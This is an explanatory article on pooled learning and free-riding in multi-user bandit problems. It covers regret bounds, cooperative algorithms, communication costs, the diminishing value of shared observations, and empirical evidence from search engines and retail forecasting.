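# Pooled Learning and Free-Riding in Multi-User Bandit Problems

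## What is a bandit problem with many users?

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs the chooser does not know and can learn only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe a gambler at a machine with several levers, each of which pays out at its own hidden rate. The gambler wants to find the best lever, but each pull used to search for it might have earned more on a different lever. Doctors choosing between treatments and shops setting prices face the same problem. When many people face the same choice and can learn from one another, the problem changes because each person can use information from other people's trials without risking a lower payoff to get it.

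Commuting is a good example. A Londoner can usually reach work by several routes, and the schematic Underground map is little help in ranking them. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) cite a calculation that distances on the map and distances on the ground correlate at only 0.22. Commuters therefore have to try routes to know them, but most mornings the familiar one seems good enough. On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time, and many people had to travel some other way. Some of them kept the new route after every station had reopened. They could have gone back, so they presumably preferred the new route, which had been available all along. Larcom and colleagues conclude that people experiment too little in normal times.

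In bandit terminology, each route is an arm and the commuter is a user (many papers say agent or player). The habitual route is close to a safe arm, whose average payoff the user already knows. An untested route is a risky arm, and the user's belief is the probability they currently give to that arm being good. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) uses a simple version of this set-up as its running example: the risky arm has either a high or a low average payoff, the safe arm's average payoff is in between, and each risky payoff includes random noise. The belief then summarizes everything the user has learned, rising a little after a good journey on the new route and falling after a bad one.

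Exploration means choosing an arm for what it will reveal although another looks better now. Exploitation means taking the arm that looks best. To judge how well a user balances them, computer scientists mostly use regret, the payoff lost over all rounds compared with always choosing the best arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, writes it as

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)],

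where T is the number of rounds, μ* is the average payoff of the best arm, and μ(a_t) is the average payoff of the arm chosen in round t. A user who spends 100 rounds on an arm that pays 0.7 when another pays 0.9 has a regret of 20.

A user who stays on the wrong arm adds to their regret at a steady rate. A rule that tries every arm a fixed number of times and then commits to one can hold regret to the order of T^(2/3), and a rule that adapts to results can hold it to the order of √T. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 10,000 against 1,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. No rule avoids regret entirely. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) proves that if a user learns alone and their regret reliably grows no faster than T^c for some c below 1, they must on average try every arm, including the bad ones, at least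 on the order of log T times. Several users might hope to share this exploration.

Economists more often score a user by discounted payoff, in which a payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by β^t, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, note that this is equivalent to a game that stops with probability 1 − β in each round, so at β = 0.9 the user can expect about ten rounds. A user with β near 0 has almost no use for information. A patient user will try a risky arm even when its average payoff is below the safe arm's, as long as the safe payoff is below the risky arm's Gittins index, which is the safe payoff at which a lone user is indifferent between the two arms. The index is above the risky arm's average as long as there is something to learn about that arm. A theorem about regret need not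 hold for discounted payoff, or vice versa.

### Three learning rules

A greedy rule picks the arm with the best estimated average so far. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. Each arm's bonus shrinks as that arm is tried more often. Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, draws a random value for each arm from the current belief about it and picks the arm with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the data.

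Russo and colleagues give an example in which the rules choose differently. A user has tried one arm 1,000 times with 600 successes, a second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third five times with two successes. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first. The third is probably worse too, but five tries provide little evidence. Greedy keeps choosing the first arm, most likely forever. UCB's bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, so the third arm's bonus is about fourteen times the others' and UCB chooses it next. Thompson sampling picks the first arm 82% of the time, the third 18%, and the second almost never.

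Greedy choice can also go wrong from the start. Suppose three arms succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the user happens to try the 70% arm first and succeeds twice. The user assumes a 50% success rate for the two untried arms, so the first arm now looks best. Further tries bring its estimate down towards 70%, which is still above 50%, so the user may never try the other two.

With one safe arm and one risky arm, each rule depends only on the belief p. Thompson sampling tries the risky arm with probability p. Greedy tries it exactly when its expected payoff is at least the safe arm's.

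### Adding other users

Now suppose a thousand commuters choose among the same routes. Pooling means basing each user's choices on everyone's observations. How pooling affects each commuter depends on who sees which observations, who picks the route, and whether the same route is best for everyone.

In the classic economic models all users see each other's choices and payoffs, and so hold the same belief at every moment, but people often see less. In their survey *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) observe that consumers see what others choose but not how much they enjoy it, while co-authors see each other's output but not the effort behind it. Choices alone still carry information, since a diner who keeps returning to a new restaurant has probably eaten well there. But users can also bluff. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025)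 analyses two players who take turns and see only each other's choices. One may keep experimenting to persuade the other that it is going well, and then free-ride on the other's experiments. Hörner and Skrzypacz called this choices-only case "largely unsolved". If users see nothing of one another, each faces the one-user problem.

Either the user or a platform may pick the arm. A diner chooses a restaurant, but a navigation app in effect chooses the road for a driver who follows it, and the app can send some drivers down an uncertain road for the benefit of the rest. In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, users decide only which of two platforms to join, and the platform's algorithm then picks their arms. In their notation, R_A(n) is the payoff each user gets when algorithm A learns from n users. The solo optimum is the highest R_A(1) that any algorithm achieves, which is the best a user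 can expect from their own observations alone. With N users in total, the cooperative optimum is the highest R_A(N), the best average payoff they could reach by acting as one. Much of the theory concerns where users' payoffs fall between these two optima.

Users may also be heterogeneous, meaning that the same arm is worth different amounts to different users. Jung and colleagues model diners who each put their own weights on a restaurant's decor, noise level or suitability for vegetarians, so the best restaurant for one diner may be a poor choice for another. A diner who wants to use other people's experience to beat the logarithmic regret of learning alone must know both how the others fared and what they care about. As Slivkins puts it, a system that serves such users aims for a policy that matches arms to the known features of each user, rather than for one good arm.

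When users choose for themselves, predicting what they will do requires a notion of equilibrium. A user's strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give that user a higher expected payoff, given the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per user, in which each is a best response to the rest. An equilibrium can still be bad for the group, and *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) gives two such examples for users who can choose what to share. In one, everyone learns alone and shares nothing. In the other, one user does all the exploring and broadcasts the results while the others contribute nothing.

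The difficulty is an old one in economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines a public good as non-rivalrous (one person's use takes nothing from another's) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). In its example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally is going to pay, Bob does better to let her and collect the full 100, and if she is not, paying alone would leave him 50 down. He therefore keeps his money either way, and since Sally reasons the same way, they get no station.

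Observations that everyone can see fit the definition well, since a thousand commuters can use one traveller's report of a quicker route as easily as one can. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, brought many players into the bandit problem and found that a free-rider problem "naturally arises", meaning that users explore less because others' exploration will supply the information. The comparison with the radio station is imperfect in two ways. Whether observations are non-excludable depends on who controls them, and users in Barnea and colleagues' model can withhold theirs from anyone who does not contribute. Exploration can also be worthwhile for one person acting alone, whereas the station was not.

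### A two-round example

A simple example shows when exploration is worthwhile. There are two rounds, weighted equally. A safe arm gives a reward of 0.6 each round. A risky arm is either good, giving 1 every round, or bad, giving 0 every round. The two types are equally likely, and the arm's type is fixed and the same for all users. If anyone tries the risky arm in round one, everyone learns its type before round two. Real arms can seldom be identified so quickly, but leaving out the noise keeps the arithmetic short.

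With a single user, the risky arm's average reward in round one is 0.5, so it looks 0.1 worse than the safe arm.

| First choice | If the risky arm is good | If it is bad | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arm, then safe again | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Risky arm, then the better arm | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 1.3 |

Trying the risky arm in round one gives an expected reward of 0.5. In round two the user knows which arm is better and gets 1 or 0.6 with equal chance, which averages 0.8. The total is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for playing safe in both rounds, so the lone user should explore, and 1.3 is the solo optimum. Starting with the safe arm and trying the risky one in round two yields only 1.1, because the information comes too late to use. A user who knew the type from the start would average 1.6, so expected regret is 0.3 for exploring and 0.4 for playing safe.

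The margin depends on patience and on the starting belief. If round two counts for only a fraction β of round one, exploring loses 0.1 now and gains 0.2β later, so it is worthwhile only when β is above one half. If both rounds count in full, a lone user should try the risky arm whenever the probability that it is good is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. This is the lone user's cut-off belief, below which they stop trying the risky arm. Someone who considered only the current round would need a probability of at least 0.6.

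Not all learning rules find the better plan. Greedy compares the risky arm's expected reward of 0.5 with the safe arm's 0.6, plays safe twice and gets 1.2. A UCB-style optimistic rule treats the untried arm as good until it proves bad, and averages 1.3. Thompson sampling in effect tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the rule tries the risky arm and averages 1.3 over the two rounds. If it lands tails, the rule plays safe, learns nothing and tosses again in round two, for an average of 1.15. Its overall average is 1.225, slightly below the solo optimum.

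With a second user, one try informs two people, and only one of them has to give up the 0.1. This raises the questions of whether pooling leaves every user at least as well off as learning alone, regardless of the rule for making choices, and how much of the gain from pooling is lost if each user would rather wait for somebody else to go first.

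## How much faster does each user learn when observations are pooled?

If one of m users in the two-round example tries the risky arm in round one and the rest play safe, everyone knows the risky arm's type by round two, and the others have learned it without giving up any expected reward. The explorer still averages 1.3 in total, while each of the others averages 1.4, from 0.6 in round one and 0.8 in round two. Exploring lowers the group's total expected reward by 0.1 regardless of group size, so the average regret per user is 0.2 + 0.1/m. That is 0.201 for 100 users, compared with 0.3 for a lone user. The remaining 0.2 comes from round one, when nobody yet knows which arm is better.

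Much the same happens in larger problems. Users split the loss from exploring, but some loss remains no matter how many users there are. The size of each part is easiest to see in the best case, where each arm has the same expected reward for every user, all users cooperate, and each sees the others' results immediately.

### One learner with m times as many tries

Suppose m users each choose among K arms for T rounds, making mT tries in all. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributed Bandit Learning* that a single user with mT tries could imitate the group by making its m choices for round one in sequence, then its m choices for round two, and so on. The group's total regret therefore cannot be lower than the best a lone user can achieve in mT tries. If anything, the lone user has an advantage, because they can use the result of each try before making the next.

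The group can also come close to that limit. *QuACK* (Howson, Filippi and Pike-Burke, 2024) gives a construction that works with any one-user learning rule. One user, the leader, runs the rule. The others copy the leader's choices and send back their payoffs, which the leader stores in a separate queue for each arm. When the rule picks an arm whose queue holds a payoff, the leader feeds that payoff to the rule and asks for the next pick without trying the arm. If the queue is empty, the leader tries the arm.

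Pooling works because an arm's payoffs follow the same distribution whoever tries it, so the rule gets the same kind of data as if one user had made every try. Howson and colleagues prove that the group's total regret is at most the one-user rule's regret over mT tries, plus a term for the distance that messages travel.

### The two bounds

Suppose a lone user makes T tries among K arms, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the best arm's average payoff is Δ higher than every other arm's. After n tries of an arm, its observed average is usually within about √(log T/n) of the true one. The user can rule out an inferior arm once that margin shrinks to about Δ, which takes about log T/Δ² tries. Each of those tries adds Δ to the user's regret, so each inferior arm adds about log T/Δ, and the total for K arms is at most about K log T/Δ.

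A group that pools its observations needs about as many total tries to rule out an arm as a lone user does. The only change is that T becomes mT inside the logarithm, which has little effect. Dividing the total regret among the m users gives a per-user regret of order K log T/(mΔ).

Suppose there are 10 arms, the best arm's average reward is 0.5 higher than that of each other arm, and each user plays 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constant factors, a user learning alone has a regret of about 9 × ln(10,000)/0.5, or 166. If 100 users pool their observations, they make 1,000,000 tries in total, and their combined regret is about 9 × ln(1,000,000)/0.5, or 249, which is about 2.5 per user.

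That bound is useless when Δ is tiny, since it grows without limit as Δ shrinks. But a user who never notices a small lead loses at most Δ per round, or ΔT overall. Regret is worst when the bound equals ΔT, which happens at Δ ≈ √(K log T/(mT)) and gives a regret of about √(KT log T/m). The best one-user rules remove the logarithm, which leaves a worst case of order √(KT/m) per user.

With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the per-user regret scale √(KT/m) is about 316 for a lone user and 32 for each of 100 users. The worst-case lower bound that Howson and colleagues quote, converted to a per-user figure, is √((K−1)T/m)/27, or about 11 alone and 1.1 in the group. The constant 1/27 makes these figures much smaller, but the ratio is again ten.

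Here 100 users cut the regret only tenfold, compared with a factor of about 67 in the previous example, because the worst case is a different problem for each group size. The lead that causes the most regret is about 0.03 for a lone user and about 0.003 for a group of 100. If the lead stays at 0.03, pooling among 100 users cuts the regret from about 316 to about 3, ignoring logarithms. The square-root gain applies to a guarantee that covers every possible lead, while on any particular problem with a clear best arm the gain is close to a factor of m once T is large.

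### Choosing at the same moment

Users who act simultaneously cannot learn from each other within a round. Barnea and colleagues analyse a version of UCB for fully cooperative users in which everyone chooses the same arm each round. Even when one more try of an arm would be enough, the group makes m. Each user tries every arm at least once, which can add up to K to their regret, for a total of order K log T/(mΔ) + K. Thompson sampling with a shared random draw has the same extra K, on top of √(KT/m). In the example with a lead of 0.5, trying each inferior arm once adds 4.5 to every user's regret, more than the 2.5 from their share of the necessary exploration.

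Spreading the users over the arms avoids most of this waste. Successive elimination keeps trying all the remaining arms and drops an arm once the data show it to be worse than another. When the users divide evenly among the remaining arms, Barnea and colleagues get a per-user bound of K log T/(mΔ) with no extra K. CAOS, their mechanism for self-interested users, aims for the same bound. In the example, ten users on each arm take six rounds to collect the 55 or so tries that each arm needs. The average user still loses 0.45 in the first round, however large the group is, because nobody has any information yet.

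Average regret can also hide an unequal split between users. *Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2023) compares algorithms that all reach the best possible total regret. In one of them, DPE2, a leader does nearly all the exploring and the others follow its findings, so the leader's regret is of order K log T, as it would be if it learned alone. That is a poor outcome if the worst-off user matters. The paper gives the example of a drone swarm, in which one misbehaving drone can crash into the rest. QuACK also has a leader, but its followers repeat the leader's tries, so they share the regret from exploring.

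### The price of messages

If every user reports every payoff to every other user, the number of messages grows with m²T, which is 100 million for 100 users and 10,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues show that almost all of these messages are unnecessary. Their protocol keeps per-user regret at order √(KT log T/m) while sending about m log(mK) numbers in total. That is roughly 700 in this case, before constants, and the total does not grow with T.

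The users first spend a short period alone, discarding clearly bad arms, and then split the remaining arms among themselves at random. They then work in phases, each with four times as many tries per arm as the last, which halves the margin by which an arm must trail before the users drop it. While many arms remain, each user needs to report only the best average among their own arms at the end of each phase. Precision improves so quickly that a handful of reports is enough. But Wang and colleagues prove that if the users send fewer than some fixed fraction of m numbers in total, the worst-case regret per user is still of order √(KT), so the gain from pooling is lost.

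Yang and colleagues let users communicate only on demand. Each user remembers the average that everyone agreed on at the last exchange and estimates the current pooled average by assuming that the others' recent payoffs resembled the user's own. If the two differ by too much, the user calls for a new exchange. Every user's regret is then of order K log T/(mΔ), with about Km log(1/Δ) messages in total. In simulations with 50 users, 100 arms and payoffs modelled on advertising click rates, the method sent the fewest messages of the six compared, but its total regret was higher than that of three rivals. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher regret to its use of elimination, since UCB-style rules tend to do better in practice.

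Two exchanges of results can be enough for every user to settle on an arm. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Collaborative Learning in Bandits* (Shidani and Vakili, 2023) studies users whose payoffs are weighted averages of what the whole group observes. Each user tries every arm about √(log T) times, and the group shares the results to plan a second, targeted round of exploration. After one more exchange, everyone normally settles on an arm. The probability that the group needs further communication is at most 1/log T. This bound is still 11% at T = 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees that two exchanges will almost always be enough only over very long horizons.

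*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) notes that earlier methods needing fewer than about log T messages rely on a single best arm, and that it is not known whether so few messages are enough when several arms tie for best. Its own algorithm uses about m log(mT) broadcasts, or around 14 per user in the running example. It still cuts each user's regret by a factor of m, even if an adversary has tampered with some of the payoffs.

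How much faster users learn depends on what they share as well as how often. In Shi (2026), *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, an adversary can distort payoffs by a total amount Γ. When users share raw payoffs, one distorted payoff can enter everybody's estimates, and each user's extra regret can reach order Γ. If they share only summaries or recommendations, each user's extra regret is of order Γ/m, and the rest of the regret stays at the level of a fully centralised learner.

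### Waiting for news on a network

Often users can communicate only with their neighbours in a network, who pass observations on one step per round. The diameter D of the network is the number of steps between its two most distant users. A simple solution is for everyone to ignore each observation until it is D rounds old. All users then act on the same data, as if they were a single learner who gets results D rounds late.

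In *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour prove that this waiting scheme adds D log K + K to each user's K log T/(mΔ). The best earlier guarantee of this kind added KD. They then remove the dependence on the diameter with Coop-SE, an algorithm in which users run successive elimination on the information they have received so far and pass on both payoffs and news of arms they have dropped. The additional regret is of order K² + K√(log T) on any connected network.

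The difference is large on a ring, where information spreads slowly. The following figures are for 10 arms, a lead of 0.05 and a million rounds, and again leave out constants.

| Per-user regret on a ring | 100 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 2,490 | 2,490 |
| Earlier bound, adding KD | 525 | 5,000 |
| Waiting until news is D rounds old | 150 | 1,160 |
| Coop-SE | 160 | 140 |

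For 1,000 users, the earlier bound exceeds the regret of a user who learns alone, so it does not guarantee that cooperating helps. The waiting scheme also does worse with 1,000 users than with 100 because the ring is longer. Coop-SE does not have this problem.

Users on a ring don't need observations from the most distant users, because even on a sparse network a user can hear from roughly τ others in τ rounds, and each of them has made up to τ tries. The number of observations therefore grows in proportion to τ², so a user who needs n of them waits only about √n rounds. This argument also requires nearby users to be trying the same arms. Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour prove that they do so for long enough, because messages about dropped arms keep their choices aligned.

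Delay in sharing observations unavoidably adds some regret. In one example, users stand in a line, and one of K arms always gives a reward of 1 while the rest always give 0. After τ rounds, a user knows the results of only about τ² tries, so it takes on the order of √K rounds to hear about the good arm. Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour use this to prove a lower bound of order √(KT/m) + √K on the regret of at least one user, no matter how many users there are. Coop-SE adds a K² term, and it is an open question how much of the gap between √K and K² can be closed.

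Passing on every observation also makes messages long. A version of Coop-SE in which users send running totals for one arm at a time has nearly the same regret bound with messages of about log(mK) bits. Another version limits users to about log T rounds of communication, but its regret bound has extra factors of log K and an added term of order K log K log T. Nobody has yet combined short messages and few rounds with the same regret. The proof also does not carry over to UCB or Thompson sampling, which try some arms so rarely that neighbours' choices can diverge.

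QuACK's additional regret per user is at most three times the average distance to the leader, multiplied by the sum of the arms' gaps. If the nine inferior arms each trail by 0.5, this upper limit is about 340 on a ring of 100 users but only 13 on a star with the leader at its centre. Actual regret may be much lower. Howson and colleagues simulated 196 users on a ring, a grid and a star, with an average reward of 0.5 for one arm and 0.45 for the other nine. With UCB as its learning rule, QuACK had clearly lower regret on all three networks than two earlier methods in which neighbours repeatedly average their estimates.

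All these gains assume that each arm has a fixed average payoff and that users want the same thing. When there are M equally common tastes and users can't tell who shares theirs, Chawla, Vial and colleagues (2023) get a per-user regret of order (MK/m + M) log T/Δ in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Multi-Armed Bandits*.

Pooling helps much less if payoffs can change arbitrarily from round to round, because knowing every arm's past payoffs is then of limited use for predicting future ones. *Individual Regret in Cooperative Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bar-On and Mansour, 2019) proves a per-user regret bound of order √((1 + K/N)T), up to logarithms, for a user with N neighbours. However large N is, this stays above √T, which is 100 in the example with 10,000 rounds. When payoffs also differ between users and the goal is to find the arm with the best average across the network,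 regret without communication grows in proportion to T. For that problem, *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound that includes a term of order √T/ρ^(1/4), where ρ is smaller for more poorly connected networks. Adding users does not shrink that term unless they also improve the connections.

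## Is each extra shared observation worth less than the one before?

Usually it is, and the two-round example shows why. Suppose n users share their results and each follows Thompson sampling, in effect tossing a fair coin between the arms, so round one averages 0.55. With probability 2^(−n) every coin sends its user to the safe arm, nobody learns anything, and round two averages 0.55 as well. Otherwise everyone knows the risky arm's type and round two averages 0.8. Each user therefore expects a total of

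1.35 − 0.25 × 2^(−n).

A second user raises the lone user's 1.225 to 1.2875, a third raises it to about 1.319 and a fourth to about 1.334. Each newcomer closes half of the remaining gap to 1.35, so each adds half as much per person as the one before. But a newcomer to a larger group helps more people. The second user adds 0.0625 for the one person already there, and the third adds half that for each of two people, so the total gain to existing users is the same. From the fourth user on, the total gain falls too.

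The ceiling of 1.35 comes from the learning rule. Thompson sampling sends about half the group to the risky arm in round one, however large the group is, although one explorer would be enough. Just two users can average 1.35 if they agree that only one of them will explore.

In this example, one try is enough to learn everything. Noisy payoffs take more tries, because the standard error of an average (its typical distance from the true value) shrinks only with the square root of the number of tries. For an arm that succeeds about half the time, the standard error is 0.05 after 100 tries, 0.025 after 400 and 0.005 after 10,000.

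The value of data for making a choice falls off faster than that. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, model a firm that tries a new idea on n customers and adopts it if the estimated gain is positive. They prove that in very large samples the value of one more customer falls in proportion to 1/n². The firm has much chance of choosing wrongly only if the true gain is within about one standard error of zero, and the probability of that is proportional to 1/√n. A wrong choice loses at most about one standard error, which is also proportional to 1/√n. The expected loss is therefore proportional to 1/n, and one more customer reduces it by an amount proportional to 1/n². Doubling the data cuts the value of the next observation to a quarter.

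### When one observation is worth nothing

Small samples can behave differently. Suppose a risky arm succeeds 80% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad, and the probability that it is good is 0.2. A success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0, so the risky arm's average reward is 0.32. The safe arm gives 0.55. A user prefers the risky arm only if they believe the probability that it is good is above 7/12, or about 0.58.

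A success is four times as likely from a good arm as from a bad one, so it multiplies the odds that the arm is good by four. The odds start at 1 to 4, and one success makes them even. At a belief of 0.5, the risky arm is worth 0.5, less than the safe arm's 0.55. A failure lowers the odds. The user stays with the safe arm either way, so the first observation is worth nothing.

Two successes raise the odds to 4 to 1 and the risky arm's average to 0.68. This happens 16% of the time and raises the user's expected reward by 0.13, so two observations are worth 0.0208. A third observation adds almost nothing because a failure cancels a success, and the user still needs at least two more successes than failures to choose the risky arm.

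| Observations | Successes needed to switch | Value for one later choice | Added by the last observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No result is enough | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0208 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0234 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 3 or more | 0.0333 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 4 or more | 0.0350 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 4 or more | 0.0403 | 0.005 |
| Certainty | | 0.05 | |

Pooling is especially useful here. If two users have one result each, neither result is useful on its own, but sharing them lets both users make a better choice.

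The initial loss from exploring also matters. The first try of the risky arm lowers expected payoff by 0.23. The explorer can stop if it fails, and a second try after a success lowers expected payoff by only 0.05 more, so the plan's expected loss is 0.246. The results add 0.0208 to the expected payoff of each later choice, which makes up for that loss once 12 later choices can use them. A user with only a few choices left should not start, but a dozen users with one choice each would gain as a group if one of them did.

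Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found the general form of this pattern in 1984. As Azevedo and colleagues summarize it, a person who starts with no information may, under certain conditions, gain nothing from the first small amount. A very weak signal changes the person's belief too little to change their choice. If more information eventually becomes valuable, its value must grow at an increasing rate over some range. Economists call this a nonconcavity in the value of information.

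*Another Look at the Radner–Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, by Hector Chade and Edward Schlee (2002), pointed out that the conditions for this nonconcavity can be restrictive. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) notes that the original Radner–Stiglitz result covers only signals with finitely many possible values, and quotes Chade and Schlee's view that "there ought to exist a rich class of problems" with diminishing returns throughout.

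One exception is a user who starts out indifferent. If the safe arm's reward in the example were 0.32 instead of 0.55, a single success would decide the user's choice, and the first observation would be worth 0.0576.

Azevedo and colleagues found another exception, which occurs when a few arms are far better or worse than the rest. Suppose the probability that an arm's effect is larger than x falls roughly as x^(−α). If α is above 3, big effects are so rare that a tiny test is almost never convincing, and the first observations are worth next to nothing. If α is below 3, most of the value comes from a few outliers, which even a tiny, noisy test can detect, so the first observations are the most valuable.

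Azevedo and colleagues then estimated the tail coefficient at between 1 and 2, using 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing. The average experiment used about 20 million users. They conclude that Bing's tests are too large and that it should test more ideas on fewer users each. They warn against extending the estimate to smaller or newer products.

Even where returns rise at first, the rise can be short. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive an exact formula for the value of testing an idea when beliefs about its effect follow a bell curve. In their example, a firm with 1,000 business units expects an idea to cut revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the idea has about a 16% chance of helping. The noise in a single unit's result has a standard deviation of 30 points. Each extra unit tested adds more value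 than the one before up to the 18th, and less after that. By their formula, 18 units give about 12% of the value of perfect information, 100 units give 62% and all 1,000 give 95%. If testing all 1,000 units would cost 1% of revenue, the best test uses 110.

### How the value changes over time

Observations are worth most while a user is still unsure which arm is best. As the last section explained, ruling out an arm that trails by Δ takes about log T/Δ² tries. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) cites a result by Shivaswamy and Joachims that a user who starts with about log T past observations of each arm can keep regret over the next T rounds below a constant that doesn't depend on T.

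If the best arm leads by 0.5, a user with 10,000 rounds ahead needs roughly 37 observations per arm, ignoring constants, and a user with a million rounds needs about 55. A newcomer who inherits that many has little left to learn, so a pool of 100,000 observations per arm helps them barely more than a pool of 100. The total exploration a group needs depends on the same logarithm.

The result requires observations of every arm. A pool can hold a million reports on a popular restaurant and three on one that opened last week. Another report on the popular one is worth nearly nothing, but a few more on the new one could change where people eat.

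The value of shared data also depends on the algorithm that uses it. Li and colleagues study two recommendation algorithms that learn from a common pool. A greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T when it learns alone. When it shares data with a UCB algorithm, its regret falls to a constant, because UCB keeps trying the arms that greedy would have neglected. UCB's regret is of order log T with or without sharing.

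This can mislead a company that compares the two algorithms by giving each to half its users. The greedy half does better because it gets UCB's exploratory data without making the exploratory choices. If the company then moved everyone to the greedy algorithm, nobody would produce that data, and regret would again grow in proportion to T. The company would have credited the greedy algorithm with a benefit that came from UCB's highly valuable observations.

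When arms change over time, old observations become less useful and new ones more useful. In the two-round example, knowing the risky arm's type is worth 0.2 in round two. If the type is redrawn between rounds with probability r, with good and bad again equally likely, an arm that was good in round one pays 1 − r/2 on average in round two, and the value of knowing its earlier type falls to 0.2 − r/4. At r = 0.4 that value is 0.1, just enough to make up for a lone explorer's loss in round one. At r = 0.8 it is zero. Restaurants change chefs and commuters move house, so users may need fresh observations on questions that their pooled data once settled.

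Large platforms also want more data because they look for small improvements once they have found the big ones. An effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many observations to detect. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues quote researchers who report that Google was not satisfied with its traffic "even with 10 billion searches per month".

### Measured returns in search and forecasting

Search engines are a useful test because each query resembles a small bandit problem, in which the links are the arms and a click suggests that the user found what they wanted. Most studies measure quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

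Comparing common queries with rare ones would overstate the effect of data, because many common queries, such as "facebook.com", are also easy. He, Kannan and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *Scale Effects in Web Search* by tracking queries that were new to the search engine as searches accumulated. Between a query's 300th and 1,900th search, the click-through rate rose by about two percentage points.

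Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, followed 43,991 search terms, all new to Bing's records, for a year. People who search for a news event early may be keener to click than those who search later, so the click-through rate for the same query can drift even if the results stay the same. Allcott and colleagues therefore counted only changes in clicks they could attribute to a change in the top result.

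They found that the click-through rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of past searches, and they estimate that each doubling adds about half a percentage point. Going from one search to two therefore adds about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and a single extra search after the first 1,000 adds less than a thousandth of a point. They estimate that Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if Bing had Google's data. They acknowledge that this estimate rests on strong assumptions. In particular, few new queries ever become very popular, so they had to extrapolate to popular queries.

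A logarithmic curve never becomes completely flat, but where most searches fall on it matters a great deal. More than 38.7% of Bing searches were for queries that users entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports the more direct experiment, run with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. For 493 of the queries, human assessors who did not know where the results came from rated their quality on a seven-point scale.

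For the more popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz's results were as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising with all of the data. Users entered each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74% of the traffic. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. The experiment does not show whether Cliqz could have caught up with more data, or how much of the gap was due to Google's algorithm.

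The way Klein and colleagues reduced the data could bias the results in either direction. They multiplied each click count by the chosen fraction and rounded down. A link with ten past clicks keeps five at the 50% level, but a link with one click loses it at any level below 100%. In a real sample half the size, some of those single clicks would survive, so the rounding may exaggerate how much rare queries benefit from the last half of the data. Klein and colleagues point out an opposite bias, because a real small sample would also distort the relative counts by chance and their method leaves this out. Cliqz also did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller data sets, which probably makes the measured gains from data too small.

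The Bing and Cliqz results are compatible. Bing is much larger, so it already has more observations of most rare queries and should gain less from additional data. The type of data also matters. In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi found that click-through on Yahoo searches rose by 3 to 5 percentage points between a query's first search and its 5,000th. It rose faster when the search engine also knew more about the users, so more data on users made additional data on a query more valuable.

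Retail forecasting is a contrasting case. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's sales data to test whether forecasts improve with the number of products, N, and the number of periods each has been on sale, T. Statistical theory suggests that errors should shrink at the rate 1/√N + 1/√T. In practice, forecasts improved as a product's own history grew longer, but adding more products made almost no difference. Pooling across products would help only if the forecasting system could use one product's sales to predict another's.

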